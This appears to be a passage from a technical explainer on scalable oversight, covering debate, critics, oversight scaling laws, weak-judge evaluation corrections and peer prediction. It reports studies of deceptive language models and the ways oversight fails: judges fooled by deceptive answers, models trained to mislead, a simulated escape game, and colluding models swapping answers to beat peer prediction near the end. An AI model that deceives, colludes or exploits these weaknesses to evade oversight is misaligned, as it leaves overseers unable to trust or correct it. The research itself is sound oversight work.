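The quotations probably account for most of debate's advantage here. Two models looking for evidence on opposite sides are likely to quote the relevant passage between them, so the judge only has to read it. A lone consultant can leave out any passage that counts against its answer. This resembles the earlier finding that judges catch more errors when they can see the source. Debate with quotations is useful if the judge has no time to read a long document, but its advantage here doesn't show that a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

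### When the judge has the same information

Five of Kenton and colleagues' datasets had no hidden article. They covered exam questions, common misconceptions, logic, graduate-level science and school mathematics. Debate still beat assigned consultancy on these, but whether it beat direct answering depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
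| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. One result just under the usual cut-off of 0.05 is weak evidence when several judges were tested. Debate and direct answering also didn't differ significantly on a ninth dataset, which included images (p = 0.11).

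Kenton and colleagues think the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges are the most informative about oversight. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit from reading a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. With GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, debate had a small benefit or none.

When the judge can see all the information the debaters have, a debate gives it only more reasoning, half of which supports the wrong answer. A judge that can't tell good reasoning from bad may abandon an answer it would have got right. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training also contributes, since models get far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. Fine-tuning the judges might help. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and having the judge write out its own reasoning first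 either made it perform worse or had no effect.

Open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it, gave a more useful result. In open consultancy, where the consultant argues unopposed, judges were about as convinced when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, they were much better at noticing wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

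How much an opponent helps the judge depends on how often the stronger model is right. In an invented example, a judge agrees with a consultant 90% of the time, whether the consultant is right or wrong. With an opponent, it agrees with 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the stronger model is right 84% of the time, the opponent barely helps: the judge's accuracy is 77% with consultancy and 78% with debate, and it would have scored 84% by always agreeing. If the stronger model is right only 71% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 67% with consultancy and 72% with debate, just above the 71% it would get by always agreeing.

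Debate can therefore catch many more errors and still have little effect on overall accuracy. For training, catching errors may matter more than overall accuracy, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to give more answers like it.

### A critic that judges better than the judge

The tree example comes from an experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used newer models and let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer. The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, and the logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Software can check the answers to both.

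A stronger model wrote an answer. In consultancy, it then defended that answer in two speeches. In debate, a second copy of the model also read the answer, decided whether to agree, and argued for its view. Neither copy had to defend a position it didn't hold, so the consultancy was the open kind. The judge then labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores (described earlier) for identifying correct answers and for identifying wrong ones. This stops a judge from scoring well by accepting everything. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts them all is right 80% of the time, but its F1 is 0.89 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

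The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved alone and the gain in macro-F1 from using debate instead of consultancy, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved by stronger model | Solved by judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
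| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

Of the five differences, only the three large gains are statistically significant. In the pairings where debate helped, it lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the share of correct answers that the judge rejected stayed about the same. A consultant's explanations made judges more willing to accept any answer, and the critic gave judges a specific reason to doubt the wrong answers.

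The size of the capability gap doesn't explain why debate failed in two cases, because the Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss pairings had almost the same gap in solve rates but very different results. Models' ability to check answers better than they write them doesn't explain the failures either, because the stronger model had this ability in all five pairings.

Elasky and colleagues instead propose that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. To test this, they compared the critic's macro-F1 with the score the judge got from reading only the problem and the answer. The critic was clearly ahead in the three successful pairings, but it was slightly behind in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points ahead of Qwen3-4B, so it had no meaningful advantage over either of those judges.

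They also propose that the judge has to check the critic's objection rather than accept it on trust. They recorded how often judges' written reasoning for correct verdicts showed that the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, the rate was 88% or higher in both consultancy and debate. With a critic present, it fell from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

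One of the gpt-oss debates went wrong in this way. A program gave the right result for every input except zero, and the critic correctly objected that it failed at zero. The judge included zero in a table of checks, but described a special case that didn't exist in the code and rejected the objection with high confidence. Tracing the program would have shown that the loop never runs for an input of zero and the program prints 4.

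### How much the judge adds

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic present came within 3 points of the critic's own. Someone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly and done about as well. The judge is worth having when the critic might be dishonest, because the judge checks the critic's claims. The experiment didn't test this safeguard, since these critics' only goal was to judge the answer correctly.

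Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Without the later speeches, the judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time in the successful pairings, and their scores didn't change measurably. Elasky and colleagues also tried adding a second independent consultant on the code tasks to match the extra computation a critic uses, and report that this didn't close the gap with debate. They suggest that an answer, one critique and a judge may be enough for a single verdict.

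Later speeches may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model answered, a second criticised the answer, and in some runs the first then replied. The reply helped more when the judge was weaker. Training with a weakened judge and a reply led to nearly the same accuracy as training with a normal judge and no reply.

The two proposed conditions explain the results well, but the experiment covered only five pairings. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether debate would help if only one held. Two of the three successes were on logic puzzles, where the judges were much further behind the stronger models, so the kind of task might matter too.

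The gains also depend on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the Qwen3.5-122B pairing shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The debate score hardly changed, but the consultancy score rose, because the original prompt had encouraged scepticism and made the judge reject many correct answers. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure. They didn't repeat the logic tests with the simpler prompt, so those gains could shrink too. They didn't train any models on the judges' verdicts or test tasks without checkable answers.

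Before relying on debate, a user can test both conditions on a small set of answers with known labels. First, the critic and the judge mark the answers separately, which shows whether the critic is more accurate. The user then gives the judge the critic's messages and reads some of the judge's reasoning to see whether it works through the cases or only paraphrases the objection.

### Estimating what happens as the gap grows

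Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how well oversight works as the gap between overseer and system widens. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of $E_G$ and the system has a rating of $E_H$, the overseer succeeds with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer rated 400 points lower succeeds one time in eleven, or about 9%.

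These ratings measure skill in one game, such as judging a debate, so each model gets one rating as overseer and another as the system trying to defeat oversight. Engels and colleagues compared both with a rating of general ability, taken from a website where people choose between two models' answers. They assume that skill at the game stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum level, then rises in a straight line until ability reaches a second level, and stays flat after that.

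In debates about common misconceptions, better models were better judges but not better at misleading a judge. Engels and colleagues expected that better models would not be better debaters, since the two sides argue against each other. They found the same pattern on two other datasets but not on a fourth. Each dataset had only 20 questions.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to model nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Adding steps narrows the capability gap at each step but creates more chances to fail, since every step has to succeed. They therefore looked for the number of steps that gave the best overall odds of success.

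With a general gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a party game about finding a hidden enemy, 10.0% for finding malicious code and 9.4% for preventing a simulated escape. These rates are not directly comparable, because a judge that picks one of two debaters at random is right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

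The 51.7% is also an extrapolation. The general ratings of the models in the study spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so no pair was 400 points apart. The estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the data and that each step's success is independent of the others. The figure is better read as a sign that debate's advantage could shrink to almost nothing than as a forecast.

### Judges who expect the model to be right

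Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, can also affect human judges. A judge who knows that a model is usually right may look for reasons to accept its answer. A standard debate can guard against this because the judge may not know which answer the model would have chosen, but this protection is lost when the judge assesses an answer the model has already given.

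In a 2025 experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people questioned a model about law, medicine and Lojban. The experiment also tested a simple remedy by having half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. This is roughly a one-round debate before the questioning.

The participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but their accuracy hadn't improved significantly more. Reading both arguments did help on questions where the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. The probabilities these participants gave for their answers were somewhat less accurate overall.

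In 72 cases, a participant chose the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or both. These participants had found something they could check without being experts, but a more capable model may contradict itself less often.

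Looking things up didn't remove the bias either. In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online, and one group also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. While checking an answer, people may find true information that doesn't address the error, which can make them more confident without good reason.

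### Letting the models resolve their disagreement

Debaters have to keep defending their positions even if the other side persuades them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting them change their answers. Two models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five rounds. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

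In Ana's case, one model might answer 6 days and the other 7.5. The crux is whether April to December is eight months or nine. Once they count the months, the first model can switch to 7.5, and the judge doesn't have to choose between two long calculations.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with debate on difficult multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B as judges. They kept only the 620 questions on which exactly one of the two stronger models was initially right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

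| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better of the two models alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average. But debate scored slightly below the 50% that choosing at random would have scored, since exactly one of the two answers was right on every question. Always using the better model's first answer would have beaten disagreement resolution on average, although the user would need to know which model was better. With GPT-4o and Claude, even two separate consultants helped the judge more than a joint discussion did.

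The judge also has very little to do in this method. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The final accuracy therefore mostly measures how often the two stronger models agreed on the correct answer. When Jiang and colleagues used more capable judges with GPT-4o and Claude, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution, perhaps because those judges could use the conflicting arguments.

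Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. Even then, the models sometimes persuaded each other to accept the wrong answer. Two dishonest models could deliberately agree on a false answer, and a judge that almost always accepts their agreement would be very unlikely to reject it.

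## Scoring whole systems when the judge is the weaker one

A benchmark score averages verdicts on hundreds or thousands of answers, so a weak judge's mistakes cancel out if they are random. But a weak judge is often wrong on the questions that separate a strong model from a slightly stronger one, and then it can rank the models in the wrong order.

### How the better model can get the lower score

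Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two newer models get the same 80 right, and of the 20 the judge got wrong, Model A gets 5 right and Model B gets 15. The judge then scores both models by comparing their answers with its own.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 80 questions the judge got right | 80 | 80 |
| Matches on the 20 questions the judge got wrong | 15 | 5 |
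| Score from the judge | 95 | 85 |
| True score | 85 | 95 |

When the judge is wrong on a yes-or-no question, a model agrees with it only if the model is wrong too. Model B therefore loses a point on every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves the general result that if there are two options and every model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy. Having more options weakens the effect, because the judge and a model can then give different wrong answers. With four options and mistakes spread evenly across the wrong ones, about 5 of Model A's 15 wrong answers would match the judge's, so Model A would score 85 and Model B about 82. The order is still wrong, but the gap is much smaller.

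Real models are not better than their judges on every question, though they can come close. To illustrate the reversal, Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4, which gets 84% of the MMLU exam questions right, grade Claude Sonnet and several invented models, made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. They also had Llama-3-70B, which gets 79% right, grade the ten best models on a public leaderboard from July 2024. Llama's grades badly scrambled the order of those ten models but didn't reverse it.

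The pattern of the judge's mistakes matters more than their number. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, the ranking stayed almost perfect. On yes-or-no questions, such a judge would give Model A about 57 points and Model B about 59. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from ten points to two, so it takes more questions to detect.

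A judge can therefore be right about most answers and still rank models in the wrong order. If it is right about 85% of each model's answers, it could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without knowing more about its mistakes, a user can trust the order only if the models' true scores are more than 30 points apart, and the best models usually differ by only a few points.

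Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case with real models and verdicts in which two judges ranked the less accurate model higher. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge Mistral Large scored Gemma 3 12B 12.7 points below Qwen, and the judge Gemma 4 31B scored it 11.5 points below.

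Both judges were larger than the models they graded, so a reversal doesn't require a small judge. Their weakness was in telling Gemma 3's correct biology answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this with Youden's $J$, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The two judges scored 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, but 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

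### Correcting the score with a few labels

If experts can label even a small random sample of a model's answers, the evaluator can measure how far the judge is off and correct for it. Prediction-powered inference does this. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge accepts answer $i$ and 0 if it rejects it, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is really correct and 0 if not. With $n$ labelled answers and a much larger number $N$ that only the judge has seen, the estimate of the model's accuracy is

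$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (z_i - v_i)$$

The first term is the judge's score, and the second is the average amount by which the judge underrated the labelled answers. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many random samples, however bad the judge is.

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, and a judge accepts 85% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Over many answers, the judge accepts 76%. Now suppose experts label 200 answers and find 156 correct (78%), while the judge accepts 146 of the same 200 (73%). The judge also accepts 76% of another 10,000 answers. Adding the 5-point gap between the experts and the judge to that 76% gives a corrected estimate of 81%.

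Another way to read this is that the judge accepted fewer of the labelled answers than of the rest, so the experts probably happened to get a slightly poor sample. The correction raises their 78% to make up for that. But the judge is unreliable, so a full three-point increase is too much. A later version, known as PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat c_\lambda = \bar z_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar v_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar v_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

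The bars denote averages. With $\lambda = 0$ the evaluator ignores the judge, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula is the same as the first one. The best weight for the judge in this example is about 0.39, which gives an estimate of 79.2%.

The weight matters a great deal when the judge is weak. Without it, adding this judge's verdicts would make the estimate less precise than using the experts' labels alone, equivalent to losing about 40 of the 200 labels. Using the best weight ensures that the verdicts don't reduce precision.

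An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. If the judge accepts a share $A$ of all answers, and its true and false positive rates are $T$ and $F$, then $A = Tc + F(1-c)$. Solving for the accuracy gives

$$c = \frac{A-F}{T-F}$$

For the judge above, this is (0.76 − 0.40)/(0.85 − 0.40), or 0.8. An evaluator could measure $T$ and $F$ once and use them for every new model without new labels, but only if the judge errs at the same rates on every model's answers, which is rarely true of a weak judge.

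Suppose a judge accepts 32% of a weak model's wrong solutions and 83% of a strong model's, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Suppose also that it accepts 90% of correct solutions from both models, and that the strong model's true accuracy is 80%. The judge would then accept about 89% of the strong model's solutions. An evaluator who corrected that figure using the weak model's false positive rate would estimate the strong model's accuracy at 98%.

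Fiedler tested this shortcut on the biology questions. The table shows the estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points.

| Judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Same error rates for both models | PPI++ with labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Sharing the error rates across models made the reversal much worse, because dividing by $T-F$ magnifies any mistake in the rates and $T-F$ was close to zero for one model. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but with Mistral Large as judge the margin of error ran from −64 to +53 points.

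PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about three times the true size. Since the method is unbiased over random samples, the error may come from an unlucky set of labelled questions. Both judges' estimates were too high by a similar amount, which fits that explanation, because PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when the judge is poor. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the judges were better, the PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the truth. The raw verdicts still put Gemma 3 about four points behind.

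*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these two kinds of correction mathematically and derives conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise. Prediction-powered inference is the safer choice for a weak judge, but it requires fresh labels for every model, so the main question becomes how many labels the judge can save.

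### The factor-of-two limit

Adding the judge's verdicts to a set of labels effectively multiplies the number of labels by an amount called the sample efficiency factor. If 200 labels plus the verdicts give an estimate as precise as 300 labels alone, the factor is 1.5.

Dorner and colleagues show that, even with unlimited free verdicts, the factor can't exceed

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{c(1-c)(T-F)^2}{A(1-A)}$$

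Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the model with 80% accuracy and the judge that accepts 85% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.45^2}{0.76 \times 0.24} \approx 0.178, \qquad \tau \approx 1.22$$

So 200 labels give at most the precision of about 243. The margin of error on the model's accuracy shrinks from about 5.5 percentage points to 5.0 at the usual 95% level.

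This judge agrees with the truth 80% of the time, since it accepts 68 of every 80 correct answers and rejects 12 of every 20 wrong ones. Comparing it with two other judges of the same model shows that agreement alone doesn't determine the factor.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement with the truth | Most that 200 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 40% | 80% | 243 |
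| 75% | 0% | 80% | 320 |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 200 |

The judge in the last row approves everything. It agrees with the truth as often as the others, but its verdicts are worth nothing.

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues covers judges like these. If a judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and the sample efficiency factor is at most 2. No unbiased method of combining the verdicts with a random sample of labels can do better.

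The rough reason is that, under this condition, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. At best, it rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones, like the judge in the middle row of the table, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The factor is 1.6 for that judge and gets close to 2 only when the model is nearly perfect. For example, it is 1.98 for a model with 99% accuracy and a judge that makes the same kind of mistakes.

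If the model is right wherever the judge is right, as in the ranking example, the limit on the factor drops further, to 1.125. For Models A and B the factor is about 1.01, so the judge's verdicts would add the equivalent of two labels to a set of 200.

Using many judges doesn't remove the limit if the panel as a whole is still right less often than the model. Panels also gain less than their size suggests, because judges make many of the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

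### Tests and exceptions

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for real judges on three benchmarks. On MMLU, each judge answered the questions itself, and the researchers marked the other models against its answers. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when the best models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and experts supplied the labels, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

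MMLU and TruthfulQA are somewhat unfavourable to judges, because judging is exactly as hard as answering for a judge that only compares answers with its own. MT-Bench is a better test of ordinary judging, but the data covered only six models. Earlier studies that applied prediction-powered inference to language models found similarly limited gains, which according to Dorner and colleagues rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

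Having the judge, Llama-3.1-405B, give each answer a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, raising the factor for every model. The factor was still below 2 for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are slightly weaker. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama-3-70B, which was about five percentage points less accurate than the judge.

A judge that is weaker overall may still be stronger in some subjects, and the theorem's condition doesn't hold in those subjects. Dorner and colleagues checked each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude or Llama-3.1-405B, the factor was below 2 in every subject. Even when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only six subjects.

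The most important exception is a task where checking is much easier than doing. The theorem compares the judge's accuracy at judging with the model's accuracy at answering, so the original limit may not apply to a small judge that has, for example, a correct reference answer or a good set of tests. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to this case. It rises from 2 to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

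The limit also doesn't apply when a strong model fails most of the questions on a hard test. Suppose the model gets 30% right, and the judge accepts 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The judge is right more often than the model, so the condition fails, but the factor is still only about 1.5. It rises to about 2.5 if the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, but judges that good are hard to find for questions at the edge of what models can do.

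Finally, the theorem covers only unbiased methods. An evaluator who accepts a small bias can sometimes get a more precise estimate from the same labels.

### Assuming that the judge is only so bad

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's accuracy and the judge's two error rates together, considering only error rates within a plausible range.

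The labelled answers fall into four groups, depending on whether each is correct and whether the judge accepted it. Let $n_{11}$ be the number that are correct and accepted, $n_{10}$ correct and rejected, $n_{01}$ wrong and accepted, and $n_{00}$ wrong and rejected. Among the unlabelled answers, the judge accepts $m_1$ and rejects $m_0$. The method looks for the values of $c$, $T$ and $F$ that make these six counts most probable, by maximising

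$$\begin{aligned}
&n_{11}\log(cT) + n_{10}\log\big(c(1-T)\big) + n_{01}\log\big((1-c)F\big)\\
&+ n_{00}\log\big((1-c)(1-F)\big) + m_1\log A + m_0\log(1-A)
\end{aligned}$$

where $A = Tc + F(1-c)$ as before. Shen and colleagues count failures instead of correct answers, but that only swaps the labels. If $T$ and $F$ can take any value, the result is about as precise as PPI++ when there are many labels. The new step is to restrict both.

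The ranges come from the labelled answers. Suppose 160 of 200 are correct, and the judge accepts 136 of them and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. The method then searches roughly between 81% and 88% for the true positive rate and between 32% and 49% for the false positive rate. These are 75% intervals, so each has about a one-in-four chance of missing the true rate, which would bias the estimate.

Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the evaluator fixes each rate at a single, slightly wrong value. Fixing the rates makes the estimate less variable, which helps most when there are few labels. But the wrong values also bias the estimate, and this bias doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, so the unrestricted method is better with enough labels. If the model rarely fails, the most important rate is how often the judge rejects a good answer.

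In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than the other methods', an improvement similar to having 10% more labels. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce.

These are useful savings, but the judges in the main tests were much larger than the models they judged. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judged a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama judged the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. The results don't show how much the method helps when the judge is the weaker model. In that case, the ranges would have to be estimated from a strong model's rare mistakes. If only 4 of 200 labelled answers are wrong, those 4 give only a very rough estimate of the judge's false positive rate.

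### Scoring answers by what they reveal about other answers

All of these methods need somebody who can label at least some answers correctly. Peer prediction is meant to work without labels. Economists developed it for surveys and online reviews, where nobody can check whether a report is true. Even so, an honest report should help predict what other honest people will say.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be very small, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another model's answer. The paper calls this small model the expert, but "predictor" describes its job better. If $y_s$ is the answer being scored and $y_t$ is the answer the predictor has to predict, the score is

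$$\log P(y_t \mid y_s) - \log P(y_t)$$

The score is positive if reading $y_s$ made $y_t$ less surprising to the predictor and negative if it made $y_t$ more surprising. Each answer's overall score is the average of these scores over all the answers it could help predict and, if there are several predictors, over all the predictors.

Suppose one model answers the question about Ana's leave with 7.5 days and shows its working. The predictor can't do the calculation on its own and gives that answer a probability of 0.10. After it reads a second model's answer, which quotes the handbook and counts nine months from April to December, the probability rises to 0.40, so the second model scores $\log(0.40/0.10)$, or about 1.39. If a third model deliberately claims that part-time staff get no leave in their first year, the probability might fall to 0.05, and that model would score about −0.69.

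The predictor only has to estimate whether one text makes another more likely, which is close to what every language model learns in training. It doesn't have to determine which answer is right.

The method is also meant to reward knowledge rather than conformity. Someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, so a good answer can help predict a bad one. It is harder for someone who has missed the difficulty to predict what a better-informed person will say.

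### Results with deceptive models

In their main test of deception, Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. The models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion. The questions came from standard tests in 85 subjects. The researchers then checked how well each copy's scores showed whether it was honest. For comparison, they had models of the same sizes as the predictors score the answers directly, as ordinary judges do.

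When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing, presumably because the deceptive answers often convinced them. Peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times the judge's size, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising trend by comparing the predictor to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone has little use for a witness, so it makes little difference whether the witness lies. A lie does much more damage to the predictions of a juror who can't work out the case and depends on the witness.

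The trend is uneven, though. In one set of tests, an honest copy and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question, and the researchers counted how often the honest copy scored higher.

| Predictor | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% |

Size doesn't fully explain how well the predictors did. The three smallest did best, but a mid-sized one did worse than a coin toss, and one as large as the participants did nearly as well as the small ones.

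Instructing a model to lie is also an artificial way to produce deception. In another test, Qiu and colleagues used a model that had learned from ordinary training on human approval to mislead people, and found a similar trend.

Spotting deception is easier than measuring accuracy. With Mistral-7B as the predictor, larger Llama-3.1 models tended to score higher than smaller ones, as they should. Across subjects, the average score correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.50. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so the more accurate models tended to get lower scores.

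The scores did worse on single answers. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24 on answers from models with up to 8 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues attribute these low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, which limits how high a correlation can go but can't make it negative.

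### Training on peer prediction scores

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to train a model. They first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered a set of questions, and SmolLM-135M, the predictor, scored the answers. The researchers built 120,000 pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

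This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the predictor was about 60 times smaller. When the researchers built the pairs from an ordinary judge's scores instead, the damaged model recovered less, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

The experiment shows that a tiny model can help undo deceptive training, but not that peer prediction can teach a model anything new. Llama could already answer many of the questions before the deceptive training, and training with peer prediction had little effect on a model that hadn't been trained to deceive. Also, three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest.

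### What the method assumes

In the theory behind the method, honest answering is a Nash equilibrium if all the models and predictors share the same beliefs about how different models' answers are related and every participant tries to maximise its score. Under the same assumptions, no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

Two models trained on different data won't have identical beliefs. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case, in which the beliefs differ but all come from the same population. With enough participants and predictors, no one can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by lying. Writing $K$ for a bound on how much the relevant probabilities can vary, $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of possible answers and $\delta$ for the chance that the guarantee fails, it is enough to have

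$$m, n \ge \frac{16K}{\epsilon}\log\left(\frac{K}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

with $n$ participants and $m$ predictors. For a question with four options, $K=2$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 1,500 of each. The experiments typically used a few participants and one predictor. Fewer may be enough in practice, but then the evidence has to come from the experiments rather than the theorem. The theorem also draws the predictors from the same population as the participants, which hardly describes a model with 135 million parameters and one with 27 billion.

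The predictor has to be honest. This is probably the easiest assumption to meet, since the software reads the probabilities directly from a small model that hasn't been trained in this game. The method also includes a separate reward for accurate probabilities, in case the predictor has to be trained, but the experiments didn't use it.

The guarantees cover only a participant that lies on its own, and nobody has a general guarantee against collusion. If all the participants agreed to swap "yes" and "no", and the predictor had learned the code, their answers would predict one another as well as before. When two or more of four participants were deceptive and Mistral-7B was the predictor, the deceptive answers scored higher. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the predictor, the honest answers usually still scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four participants were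 deceptive.

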